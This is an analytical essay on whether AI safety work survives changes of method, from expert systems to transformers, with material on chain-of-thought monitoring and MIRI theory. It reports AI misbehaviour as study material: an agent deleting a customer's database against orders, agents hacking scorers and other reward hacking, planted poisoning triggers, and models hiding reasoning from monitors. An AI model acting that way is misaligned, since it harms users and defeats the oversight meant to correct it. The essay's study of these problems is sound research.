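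If the result is roughly right, it supports both sides. Big gains came from one rare change of architecture, and refining the transformer further brings little, so a company that wants a big gain has good reason to look for the next such change. But a better architecture may look unimpressive, or even worse than the transformer, until someone tests it at great expense. Some ideas that would beat the transformer may already have been published but tested only on small networks for lack of money, and the companies that could afford a proper test have the most invested in the current design.

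### Hardware, money and finished models

Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available computers and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which lacked suitable chips for decades. The transformer's advantage over recurrent networks also depended partly on those chips. Companies now design chips and data centres around the calculations that transformers need, so a rival method that needs different calculations starts at a disadvantage.

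Specialized hardware has failed to keep an AI method in use before. In the 1980s several companies sold Lisp machines, expensive computers for running symbolic AI programs. The market collapsed around 1987, when ordinary workstations became good enough, and expert systems went out of fashion soon afterwards. But that industry was tiny compared with today's, and Lisp machines had stopped being the best way to run even the programs they were built for, which has not happened to AI chips.

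Existing trained models may discourage changes of method even more than chips do. Google made DiffusionGemma from a model it already had, and Moonshot converted 24 layers of K3 in the same way. Both developers kept most of what the original model had learned through expensive training. A new design is cheaper to try if it can inherit an old model's weights than if it has to be trained from scratch. This favours gradual change between closely related designs. It makes a sudden break with neural networks less likely, but does much less to keep any particular arrangement of layers in use.

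None of this would stop the kind of successor Steven Byrnes expects. If a brain-like learner needs only a gaming graphics card, its inventor doesn't need a data centre or anyone else's weights. Gundlach and colleagues' results are some evidence against a breakthrough that needs so little compute, because the largest gain they found grew with scale. But they studied only one family of methods over eleven years, and the brain runs on about 20 watts.

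### Forecasts of a successor

Several prominent researchers think LLMs will not lead to human-level AI. The late-2025 post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* collects part of their case. It reports that Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist, has declared that the age of scaling is over and an age of fundamental research has begun. His main complaint is that deep networks don't generalize well enough to new situations.

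The post also quotes Toby Ord's estimate that using reinforcement learning alone to achieve an improvement as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times the total computation used to train xAI's Grok 4. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. The increase would mean replacing each chip with five data centres of 200,000 chips each and using five years' worth of the world's electricity.

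Yann LeCun wants to replace LLMs with systems built around a world model, a network that predicts what would happen if the system took various actions. He set out the plan in 2022 and has since left Meta to pursue it at his own company. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, objects that LLMs learn by imitating what people have written. He thinks an intelligent system has to learn from the consequences of its own actions and keep learning for as long as it runs.

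Such doubts were common in 2025. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. One commenter on the post pointed out that the question was not limited to LLMs. Another observed that people who call something unlikely may still give it more than a 10 percent chance, and a third replied that people use the word too differently to be sure. If, to use invented numbers, the doubters gave it 10 percent on average and everyone else gave it 60, the overall average would be 22 percent, about twice the minimum Paul Christiano thought was enough to justify work on prosaic AGI.

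The events of 2026 have gone against the more confident sceptics. The post said that AGI was "not even close" and that companies could do little of value with generative AI. Since then, AI models have produced original mathematics and, by Amodei's account, sped up AI research itself. Ord's calculation may have been right about the method he considered, but developers have also used other methods and improved that one. Moonshot, for example, reworked its training system so that extra reinforcement learning would bring steady returns.

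Sutskever, LeCun and Sutton may be right that something is missing, but their proposals would hardly count as a new family of methods. LeCun's world models are also neural networks trained by gradient descent. Meta has already trained an LLM to predict what a program will do at each step as it runs, which Raschka describes as a world model added to an otherwise standard transformer. Sutton's learner would end the separation of training from deployment, the first feature on Gauthier's list, but it could still be a neural network. Even Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would be machine learning. Hardly anyone with a specific successor in mind expects a return to hand-written rules or kernel methods.

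The survey has the same limitation as evidence for method-independent theory. A respondent who doubts that scaling is enough might expect a new training recipe, a new architecture or an entirely new family of methods to supply what is missing. The survey question did not distinguish between these, and only a new family of methods would fully fit the argument that today's safety work will become useless.

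### AI in the search for new methods

AI systems now do some AI research. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, reports that Inception used swarms of Mercury 3 agents to make Mercury 3 16 percent faster, on top of what the company's staff had achieved. If AI can do research on this scale, a rate of change based on 1957 to 2018, when people did all the work, may be much too low.

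But faster research does not by itself make it more likely that neural networks will lose their lead before human-level AI arrives. Suppose AI makes all research m times as fast. The yearly rate of change goes up from r to m × r, and the time until current methods reach human level falls from t to t / m. The chance that no new family takes over before then is

e^(−(m × r) × (t / m)) = e^(−r × t),

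which is what it was before. The new method and the old one both arrive sooner, and the odds of which comes first stay the same. They change only if AI helps one kind of research more than the other.

For now it probably helps the existing methods more. Agents do best when they can quickly measure the result of each attempt, as Inception's agents could with speed. If a new architecture's advantage appears only at large scale, small tests won't show it, and large tests need computing power that the agents also use. But agents can try many strange ideas that no human team would have time for, and a learner that needs little computing power to train would also need little to test.

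If AI made the search for new families of methods five times as fast without improving existing methods, the chance that neural networks would still be in the lead at the end of 2032 would drop from 65 percent to 11 percent. This is an extreme case, and it assumes that AI agents would search well beyond neural networks. Most of what they try will probably be new kinds of neural network, because the code, chips and trained weights they start from are all for neural networks.

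## Whether safety work outlasts the method it was made for

The case for method-independent theory relies on safety work losing most of its value when the method changes. People can check how much it loses, because researchers have done safety work on hand-written rules, kernel methods and several kinds of neural network, and some of that work was for methods that have since been replaced.

Most safety work contains a problem, a concept for dealing with it, and a technique for putting that concept into practice. Some of these can outlast others. In Gauthier's analogy, collisions were still a problem after cars replaced horses, but the techniques for preventing them had to change.

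### Safety work on hand-written rules

In the late 1980s NASA paid researchers at SRI International to study how engineers could check expert systems before relying on them. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, considered how engineers could apply to AI the methods they already used on ordinary programs, such as testing, reliability measures and formal verification. *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, calls the lack of such methods for expert systems a major obstacle to their wider use. It attributes this lack to the way people developed the systems, and argues that they could verify the rules if they documented the requirements properly.

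Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) developed a formal definition of consistency for expert systems. The basic idea is simple. Two rules conflict if the same situation can trigger both and they call for incompatible actions, for example when one opens a valve because the temperature is high and the other closes it because the pressure is low. A program can look for such conflicts pair by pair. XCON's 6,200 rules form

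6,200 × 6,199 / 2 ≈ 19 million

pairs, which is a manageable number for a computer, though conflicts that arise through long chains of rules are harder to find. Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, then worked on a prototype that diagnosed faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a jet-propelled backpack for astronauts. They examined how to verify properties related to its safety, and what exactly a set of rules in its programming language means.

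None of these checks works on a neural network, which has no rules to compare, but the idea of proving that a program has a safety property survived. In 2017 researchers at Stanford built Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about small neural networks, and tried it on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons. They needed a new algorithm for this, and nobody can yet apply anything like it to a model with billions of weights. Rushby had taken the idea of proving safety properties from conventional software to expert systems, so by 2017 it had survived at least two changes in what people were checking.

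*The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) deals with a different kind of symbolic program, the planner. A planner has a list of actions, each with the conditions it needs and the effects it has, and searches for a sequence that reaches a goal. The paper adds two kinds of safety constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint prohibits a change even if a goal requires it. A "restore" constraint requires the planner to put something back as it was, unless this conflicts with a goal. For instance, a program with the goal of freeing disk space might have a dont-disturb constraint against deleting files that have no backup and a restore constraint to close any folder it opens.

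Planners could already check whether one step would undo something that another step needed. Weld and Etzioni used the same check to find steps that would violate a constraint, and showed that it took polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The planner could then look for a safer way to do the same thing, or add steps that removed the threat.

Limiting side effects is still an important problem. MIRI's 2016 agenda for learning systems included it, and in July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing. But the technique depends on a designer who has listed the effects of every action in advance, the one feature on Gauthier's list that has disappeared completely for agents. Developers can still block particular commands, and such a block works on any program because it is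 part of the computer, not the agent. It covers much less than Weld and Etzioni's check did, since an agent that writes its own programs has many ways to produce the same effect. Weld and Etzioni also expected society to reject autonomous agents without some credible means of making them safe, but society has not rejected them.

Eurisko, a symbolic program Douglas Lenat built around 1980, had rules that could create and change other rules. Each rule had a score for its worth, which went up when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery. One new rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible score. Lenat found that it only added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever other rules discovered something valuable. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rules could not modify it.

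People who train neural networks call this reward hacking and often respond as Lenat did, by keeping the scorer out of the system's reach. The problem, the concept and the rough outline of the technique therefore all carried over from Eurisko to neural networks. Lenat's fix was enough for Eurisko, but in 2026 OpenAI agents tried to hack into a scorer that was separate from their own program.

Eurisko also shows why a problem can persist without earlier work on it carrying over. Earlier work carries over only to the extent that it leaves later researchers better off than they would have been without it. If later researchers noticed reward hacking for themselves, Lenat's experience did not help them, however closely it resembled theirs.

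### Poisoned data and human feedback

In 2012 Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov studied how someone could harm a support vector machine by adding bad examples to its training data. A support vector machine has a single best solution that satisfies known equations, so they could calculate how its boundary would move as one training example changed. In tests on handwritten digits, one bad example raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent.

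Those equations do not describe a neural network, so researchers had to find other ways to do the calculation. But neural networks faced the same threat, and researchers could still treat the choice of bad data as an optimization problem. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes. Gauthier had exempted research on corrupted training data from his criticism because it was immediately useful, and it turned out to be useful later as well.

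Learning from human feedback had an easier passage, because it never had to leave the family of neural networks. In 2017 Paul Christiano and his colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a program playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. They trained one network to predict the answers by giving each clip a score, and trained the program to earn high scores. If the two clips score R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

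1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))).

A one-point lead means a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means an 88 percent chance. Statisticians had used the same formula for paired comparisons since the 1950s. With about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task they could not easily have written a reward for.

OpenAI used the same steps on GPT-2 in 2019 and later on GPT-3. People compared written answers instead of clips, and OpenAI added a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from what it had learned in pretraining. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The technique transferred easily because it does not depend on the system's internals. It needs behaviour that people can compare and a training process that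 can optimise for a score. Convolutional networks and transformers meet both requirements, but a set of hand-written rules generally can't be trained to optimise for a score.

One of the technique's weaknesses also carried over. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This is a simple version of the problem that Bowkis and colleagues expect from automated alignment research.

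### Looking inside networks

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network has learned and how the network uses it, and it has been through several changes of architecture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces this history. In 2014, researchers visualized the filters of AlexNet and found edge detectors in the early layers and detectors of more complex patterns in later ones. Over the next two years, others examined recurrent networks and found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, and the field then moved to transformers.

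Some tools came from older research. The sparse autoencoder, now a standard way to study language models, is a small second network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature stands for one concept. Barez and colleagues write that it builds directly on decades of work on sparse coding, which dates from at least the 1990s. They say only that recent work on the mechanisms inside language models "resonate[s]" with 1990s attempts to extract simple step-by-step machines from recurrent networks, which may mean that the two are similar but that the older methods were not carried over.

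Other tools were made for one architecture. Researchers mapped the original transformer's attention scores to see which words a model was using, but disagreed about whether the maps explained anything. The linear attention layers that make up most of Kimi K3 do not compute these scores. Researchers have found that Mamba, a state-space language model, implicitly attends to earlier tokens in a similar way, but they had to work out how to calculate this attention from different components.

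State-space models and modern recurrent networks are the best available test of whether tools made for transformers work on other architectures. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three such tools on Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent network.

The first tool steers a model's behaviour. Researchers record the model's internal activity on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that don't, then add the average difference to that activity while the model runs. Paulo and colleagues did this for seven behaviours, including hallucination, flattery and resistance to being shut down. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. It had almost no effect on flattery in either model. At around seven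 billion parameters, some effects were smaller in RWKV than in the transformer, but they were more consistent. Paulo and colleagues could also steer the recurrent models through their running memory, which an ordinary transformer doesn't have.

The second tool, the tuned lens, turns each layer's output into a provisional prediction of the next word. In all the models, the predictions improved from layer to layer. The tool requires only that each layer add its result to a running total instead of replacing it, which is true of Mamba and RWKV as well as transformers.

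In the third experiment, the researchers trained models to answer questions correctly if the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes if it mentioned "Bob". They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on easy questions with Alice and tested whether they could pick out the truth on hard questions with Bob. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on a comparable transformer. On two of the arithmetic tasks, the probes did no better than guessing on either model. A related test for flagging Bob's questions as unusual worked slightly less well on Mamba, with scores of 0.76 to 0.82 against 0.81 to 0.85 on the transformer.

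So the tools worked almost as well on the new architecture, at least on small models. But a probe that picks out the truth with a score of 0.78 is not good enough to rely on in any architecture, so the fact that a tool transfers well doesn't show that it is useful.

### Whether the networks learn the same things

Tools would carry over more reliably if different architectures learned the same concepts. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba with the transformer Pythia. Both models had well under 200 million parameters and were trained on the same text. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, each with 24,576 features, on every layer of both models. They then ran a million tokens through the models and, for each Pythia feature, looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with its own.

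| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Two Pythia models with different random starting points | 0.76 |
| One Pythia model, with two separately trained autoencoders | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the match by only 0.02 more than retraining the same architecture did. When Wang and colleagues compared single neurons instead of autoencoder features, they found almost no similarity. So a researcher moving from Pythia to Mamba could have expected to find most of the features they had already catalogued, but would have had to start again on the neurons.

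The best matches were mostly simple features, such as ones that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. This matters for safety because the concepts people most want to find, such as an intention to deceive, are probably complex. Two Pythia models with different starting weights also agreed less on complex features, so architecture doesn't fully explain the weaker matches.

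Wang and colleagues also studied how models complete a repeated phrase. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, a language model will usually predict "Potter". Transformers do this mainly with two attention heads, one that records which token came before each token and one that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token. Mamba has no attention heads. By altering parts of its internal state and watching the prediction change, the researchers found that a component that mixes neighbouring tokens combines "Harry" and "Potter", and one layer's running memory holds the pair until "Harry" appears again. Mamba stores the pair one token later than expected, and they could not explain why. They saw the same delay when they looked briefly at a second mechanism, which had first been traced in GPT-2. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024)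 covers that mechanism.

A later comparison makes a much stronger claim on weaker evidence. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report that 99.98 percent of Mamba's features are "aligned" with a feature in a small Pythia model. They measured the overlap between two features as the number of tokens on which both were active divided by the number on which at least one was. They set the threshold for alignment at 0.35 after seeing that all the scores lay between 0.23 and 0.41. If two features are each active on 100 tokens and score 0.35, they are active together on only about 52.

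Chance alone can produce such a score. If two unrelated features are each active on a fraction f of all tokens, their expected overlap is about

f / (2 − f),

which is 0.35 when f is 0.52. Features that are active half the time would be unusual, but Nagaraj and colleagues did not compare their scores with those of random pairs, and they acknowledge that this remains to be done. So the figure of 99.98 percent adds very little to what Wang and colleagues found.

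Researchers have begun to use these tools on larger models and on hybrids. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) extends sparse autoencoders to a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, which alternates attention with a form of linear recurrence, much as Kimi K3 does. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), Mohan, Gupta and colleagues improved the benchmark results of seven state-space models by an average of 8.27 percent just by multiplying certain internal signals by a constant. But they describe the interpretability of such models as relatively underexplored, more than two years after Mamba appeared. Even a tool that could carry over has to be adapted before it can be used. Nagaraj and colleagues, for example, could download a ready-made autoencoder for Pythia but had to train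 their own for Mamba.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring is the clearest current example of safety work that depends on how people build AI. Reasoning models write text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text gives researchers a partial record in plain language of how the model arrived at an action, which earlier neural networks did not provide. A second AI can read the record and raise an alarm.

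In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods. They warned that it might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought works better than watching only a model's actions, and that the leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains of thought usually make monitoring easier.

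The text is informative partly because of the transformer's design. A transformer uses a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If a calculation takes more steps in a row than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. As a crude lower bound, a calculation of S steps on a model with L layers requires about

S / L

written tokens. With 78 layers, 1,000 steps would take at least 13 tokens. If the model sends each token through some layers twice, for a total of 106 as in GLM-5.4, the minimum falls to 10. If it ran all 78 layers ten times, the minimum would be two. Real models are far less efficient than this, but the direction is clear. A design that allows more computation per token gives the model less need to write.

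In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and 14 co-authors (2026) measured how decisions at each stage of development affect a model's ability to reason without writing and its ability to control what its reasoning looks like. They found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve the first ability, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second. They call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

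Chain-of-thought monitoring already seems to be losing some of the visible reasoning it depends on. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report this. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends tokens through the same layers repeatedly. In tests before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tracked the properties that make models monitorable and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

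Korbak and colleagues published their recommendation in July 2025, and the institute published these results 17 months later. Neural networks remained the leading family, and most of the models involved were still some kind of transformer. Some of the loss came from changes in architecture and training recipe, but some came from better pretraining, which doesn't change the method at any level. MIRI's 2016 agenda required safety measures to keep working as systems became more capable, and this measure is already failing to meet that requirement, though no one has replaced the method.

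Developers may be able to slow the loss of monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They tried it on three test models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. It is too early to know whether this works on the largest models, or how much performance a company would give up for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already warned in its January 2026 *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers' future choices could easily destroy the capability. Whether monitoring carries over is therefore partly up to developers, since they can choose to keep a model's reasoning readable. They had no such choice with rule-checkers, which no change in neural network training could have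 kept useful.

Using one AI to check another does not depend on written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors that review an agent's actions as well as its reasoning, and any agent has to act. But if monitors can read only the actions, they lose the advantage that made written reasoning promising.

### Putting a number on carry-over

| Safety work | What changed | Problem | Concept | Technique |
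|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking rules for contradictions | Family | Survived | Survived | Lost |
| Weld and Etzioni's constraints on plans | Family | Survived | Partly survived | Mostly lost |
| Protecting Eurisko's scoring code | Family | Survived | Survived | Survived in outline |
| Poisoning of support vector machines | Family | Survived | Survived | Needed new mathematics |
| Learning from human feedback | Architecture and recipe | Survived | Survived | Survived |
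| Steering, probes and sparse autoencoders | Architecture | Survived | Survived | Mostly survived |
| Attention maps | Architecture | Survived | Survived | Had to be rebuilt |
| Reading written reasoning | Recipe, architecture and capability | Survived | Survived | Weakening |

If p now stands for the chance that the method lasts, and c for the carry-over as before, the expected share of the work's value that remains is

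p + (1 − p) × c.

Hao lists five changes of method in 61 years. At that rate, the chance that a method lasts another ten years is about 0.44. If safety work would keep half its value after a change, its expected value is 72 percent of what it would be if the method were certain to last. If it would keep only a tenth, the figure is 50 percent.

Both figures for c are defensible for a change of family. Suppose, using invented weights, that half the value of a piece of work is in the technique and half is in the problem and the concept. If the change makes only the technique useless, c is 0.5. But if later researchers would have noticed the problem and thought of most of the concept anyway, as they may have done with reward hacking, the earlier work helped them little and c is closer to 0.1. The cases from earlier families can't settle which figure is right, because they show what survived but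 not how much it helped.

The evidence is better for a change of architecture, and the carry-over is higher. Training from human feedback moved to transformers nearly intact, and the probes and steering methods kept most of their effect on Mamba. A carry-over of 0.9 seems reasonable for tools like these, though not for attention maps.

Using one carry-over for both levels can badly distort the result. By Lindy's law, transformers have a 47 percent chance of lasting another ten years and neural networks, dated from 1957, have an 87 percent chance. That leaves a 40 percent chance of a new architecture within the same family and a 13 percent chance of a new family. With a carry-over of 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the work keeps

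0.47 + 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.13 × 0.1 = 84 percent

of its value. Someone who treated every change of architecture as if it were a change of family, with a carry-over of 0.1, would get 52 percent. If neural networks date from AlexNet's victory in 2012 instead, their chance of lasting is 58 percent and the first figure falls to 61 percent. On either dating, premise 3 is plausible for families and mostly false for architectures.

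The formula also assumes that work keeps all its value as long as the method lasts, and written reasoning is a counterexample. If d is the share that remains when the method lasts but systems become more capable, the expected value is

p × d + (1 − p) × c.

With p = 0.44, c = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the work keeps only 28 percent of its value. This makes work on current methods look worse, but it doesn't necessarily favour theory that holds for any method. Someone worried about d could also look for techniques that still work on more capable neural networks, as Christiano did.

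### Which cases people remember

These cases are not a random sample. In 2022, the paper on poisoning support vector machines won a leading machine learning conference's "test of time" award, which goes to papers that turned out to matter. People retell the story of Eurisko because it sounds modern. Safety work from the 1980s that led nowhere is much harder to find, because nobody has had a reason to mention it since. Commercial value also affects which work survives. Learning from human feedback made chatbots more pleasant to use, so companies would have had a reason to adapt it to new systems even if it had done nothing for safety.

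Whether a problem seems to outlast a method also depends on how broadly the problem is worded. "Stop the program from doing harm" will apply to any method, while "stop the planner from choosing a step whose listed effects violate a constraint" became outdated when the planner did. Defenders of work on current methods will be tempted to use the broad wording, and critics will be tempted to use the narrow one.

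The transfer studies probably overstate how well tools carry over. Researchers tend to try the tools they expect to work, and a paper reporting that a tool failed is harder to publish. All the models were small compared with the leading ones, and all learned by predicting the next token of human text. Mamba and RWKV also have the same kind of running total as transformers, which the tuned lens reads. A brain-like learner of the kind Byrnes expects might share none of these features with a transformer.

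Other biases make safety work look less lasting than it may be. Very few people worked on the safety of expert systems and planners, so there were few to apply that work to neural networks. Those programs were also narrow tools whose failures had narrow causes. Work on general systems may contain more that is worth keeping.

A fairer test would include every safety paper from a single year, such as 2016, whether or not it became famous, and count those that researchers still use. Even that would give only a rough answer. If ten of a random sample of 20 papers were still in use, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from 27 to 73 percent. The test would also cover a decade in which the leading family of methods never changed.

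## Whether the theory was independent of method

A theorem holds wherever its assumptions hold, so no change in engineering can refute it. But engineers may never build anything that meets those assumptions. Method-independent theory is useful only if its theorems apply whatever method people use and establish something important about the systems people actually build, and if researchers finish the work in time.

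### What AIXI and logical induction assume

AIXI is the ideal agent behind Soares's example of the indestructible box. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), the agent outputs an action each turn, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent assumes only that some computer program, possibly with random steps, could produce the environment's behaviour.

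This description does not mention rules, kernels or neurons, but it makes strong assumptions: the agent has unlimited computing power, the reward comes from outside, and the agent and the environment are separate machines that cannot access each other's working memory.

Results about AIXI apply to a trained network only if the network comes close to meeting these conditions. A language model usually receives no reward after release, and nobody has shown that it picks its words to maximize one. A coding agent may also be able to alter the computer it runs on. AIXI can represent tampering with its reward, because the reward is part of the environment's output, but it cannot represent an agent that rewrites its own program.

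Nobody can run AIXI, so Hutter also defined a limited version that outperforms any agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per turn. Its computing time is on the order of

t × 2^l.

For programs of 100 bits, about the length of the text "Hello, world", that is roughly 10³⁰ times t. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) reports promising results from MC-AIXI-CTW, a practical approximation. But MC-AIXI-CTW is practical only because it gives up AIXI's generality by considering a narrow class of predictors.

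MIRI's best-known theorem is about uncertainty that more thinking could remove. Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π should assign a probability of about 10 percent to its being a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires reasoners to be certain of everything that follows logically from what they know.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. If the reasoner prices a sentence at 40 cents and its negation at 30 cents, a trader can buy both for 70 cents and be sure of collecting $1, without knowing what the sentence means. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited sum. Each trader's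 orders must also change continuously with the prices, which prevents paradoxes from sentences about their own price.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard and that many kinds of good reasoning follow from it. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, a logical inductor learns to assign each possible digit a probability of about 10 percent. It also learns to assign high probability to sentences in a provable pattern, often long before anyone could prove each one.

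These results hold however the reasoner works internally, but they require it to keep revising its probabilities forever while another process supplies more and more proved theorems. They also apply only in the long run. A market that meets the standard still meets it after someone replaces its prices on any finite number of days with nonsense. So no finite test could show whether a neural network is a logical inductor, and knowing that it was one would guarantee nothing about its answers today.

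No one can calculate how long to wait either, because no algorithm can decide, for every sentence, whether it is provable. If a formula gave a day by which the price of any provable sentence must be close to $1, people could find out whether a sentence was provable by checking its price on that day.

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), by other theorists, calls the result the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. But neural networks have since learned to handle unproved statements well enough to begin doing original mathematics, without a formal theory of logical uncertainty. MIRI had tried to choose problems that ordinary AI research would not deal with. Ordinary research seems to have dealt with much of the practical side of logical uncertainty, but it has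 not explained when such reasoning is reliable, which is what MIRI wanted to know.

### The AI that theorists had in mind

One objection to this work is that its idea of AI was based on the AI of its time. AIXI has an explicit goal, searches explicitly through possible actions, and keeps a list of hypotheses that it updates by Bayes' rule. When Hutter described it, a reader could easily imagine a future AI with a separate component for each. A language model instead has billions of weights, and researchers have to look for any goals or hypotheses it may have.

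Jacob Cannell raised a version of this problem in a comment on Soares's 2015 essay. If MIRI's theory was meant to cover AI in general, he asked, would its safety guarantees also cover artificial brains? If not, which types of AI would they cover? Soares said he had time to answer only one part of the comment, and he answered a different part.

Paul Christiano's description of MIRI's outlook in a 2019 talk suggests that the mismatch was deliberate. As he understood it, MIRI thought some kinds of AI were hard to align and wanted to understand enough to build an easier kind, with models and beliefs that people could interpret. On this reading, the theory was never meant to describe large networks that nobody understood. But it would then be useful only if developers adopted the easier kind of AI, so it still depended on a method that did not yet exist.

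Theorists can reply that an idealization can help people design a machine without describing it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical induction to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is also impossible to run. Solomonoff's basic idea was to consult many predictors, reward the accurate ones and penalize complexity. Methods like this are now common in machine learning, but that doesn't show that they came from his theory. Boosting, one of the most successful ways of combining predictors, came from a separate question about whether weak learning algorithms could be turned into strong ones.

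Probability theory is a better example. Developers train language models by penalizing them according to the probability p they gave to the word that actually came next:

−log₂ p.

A model's error on a word is one bit if it gave the right word a probability of one half, and two bits if it gave it a quarter. Engineers can calculate this error for every word in the training text. They can't calculate a comparable error from the logical induction criterion, because it describes an infinite sequence of prices.

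Some theorists also think MIRI chose the wrong idealization. Vanessa Kosoy, who generally sides with the theorists against Christiano, argues that formal proof is a poor model of general reasoning, and that this mistake affects much of MIRI's research. In her view, people reason by doing experiments, building models to explain the results and using those models to decide what to do next. She also points out that alignment researchers often rely on something like Solomonoff's theory when they discuss how networks generalize. Deep learning can't be carrying out even the simple bounded versions of that theory, she says, because they would take far too much computation.

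### Dewey's assessment

In 2017 Daniel Dewey published an outside assessment of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent foundations that aimed at a complete and principled account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. Dewey led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, one of MIRI's funders. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this research. They ended up with a fairly simple argument that without such an account, developers would make many mistakes, and even a minor mistake in a very powerful system could be catastrophic.

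Dewey agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying, and that basic science has an excellent record of finding important truths nobody could have predicted. But he had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms to fix a problem in an AI system or to design a system that avoided one. He thought one might in theory describe a recurrent network as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, but doubted that this would help anyone understand how the network worked or might fail. Practical approximations might also lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

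Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI's papers, and had consulted its own technical advisors. They generally understood the papers but saw little potential in them for reducing the risk from advanced AI. Dewey took this seriously, but he was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance, and few philosophers had taken that up either. He thought outsiders might be overlooking the rest of MIRI's work for similar social reasons. He also thought it would be wrong to give MIRI's view only a 1 percent chance of being closer to the truth than his own.

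Dewey gave a 20 percent chance that the theory, once mature, would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if they had done little other alignment research. He lowered this to 10 percent after allowing for other research, mainly because he thought training AI to reason from human examples and feedback was more promising. He still wanted someone to fund the theory, because few others would, and he thought MIRI was about the right size for it.

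Dewey gave the theory only a 10 percent chance, and a large part of that came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the machine learning of 2017. He thought the theory was especially unlikely to apply if it did. So he accepted part of the argument from changing methods. Since then, AI has become far more capable while still being based on neural networks, which removes much of his reason for giving the theory even a 10 percent chance.

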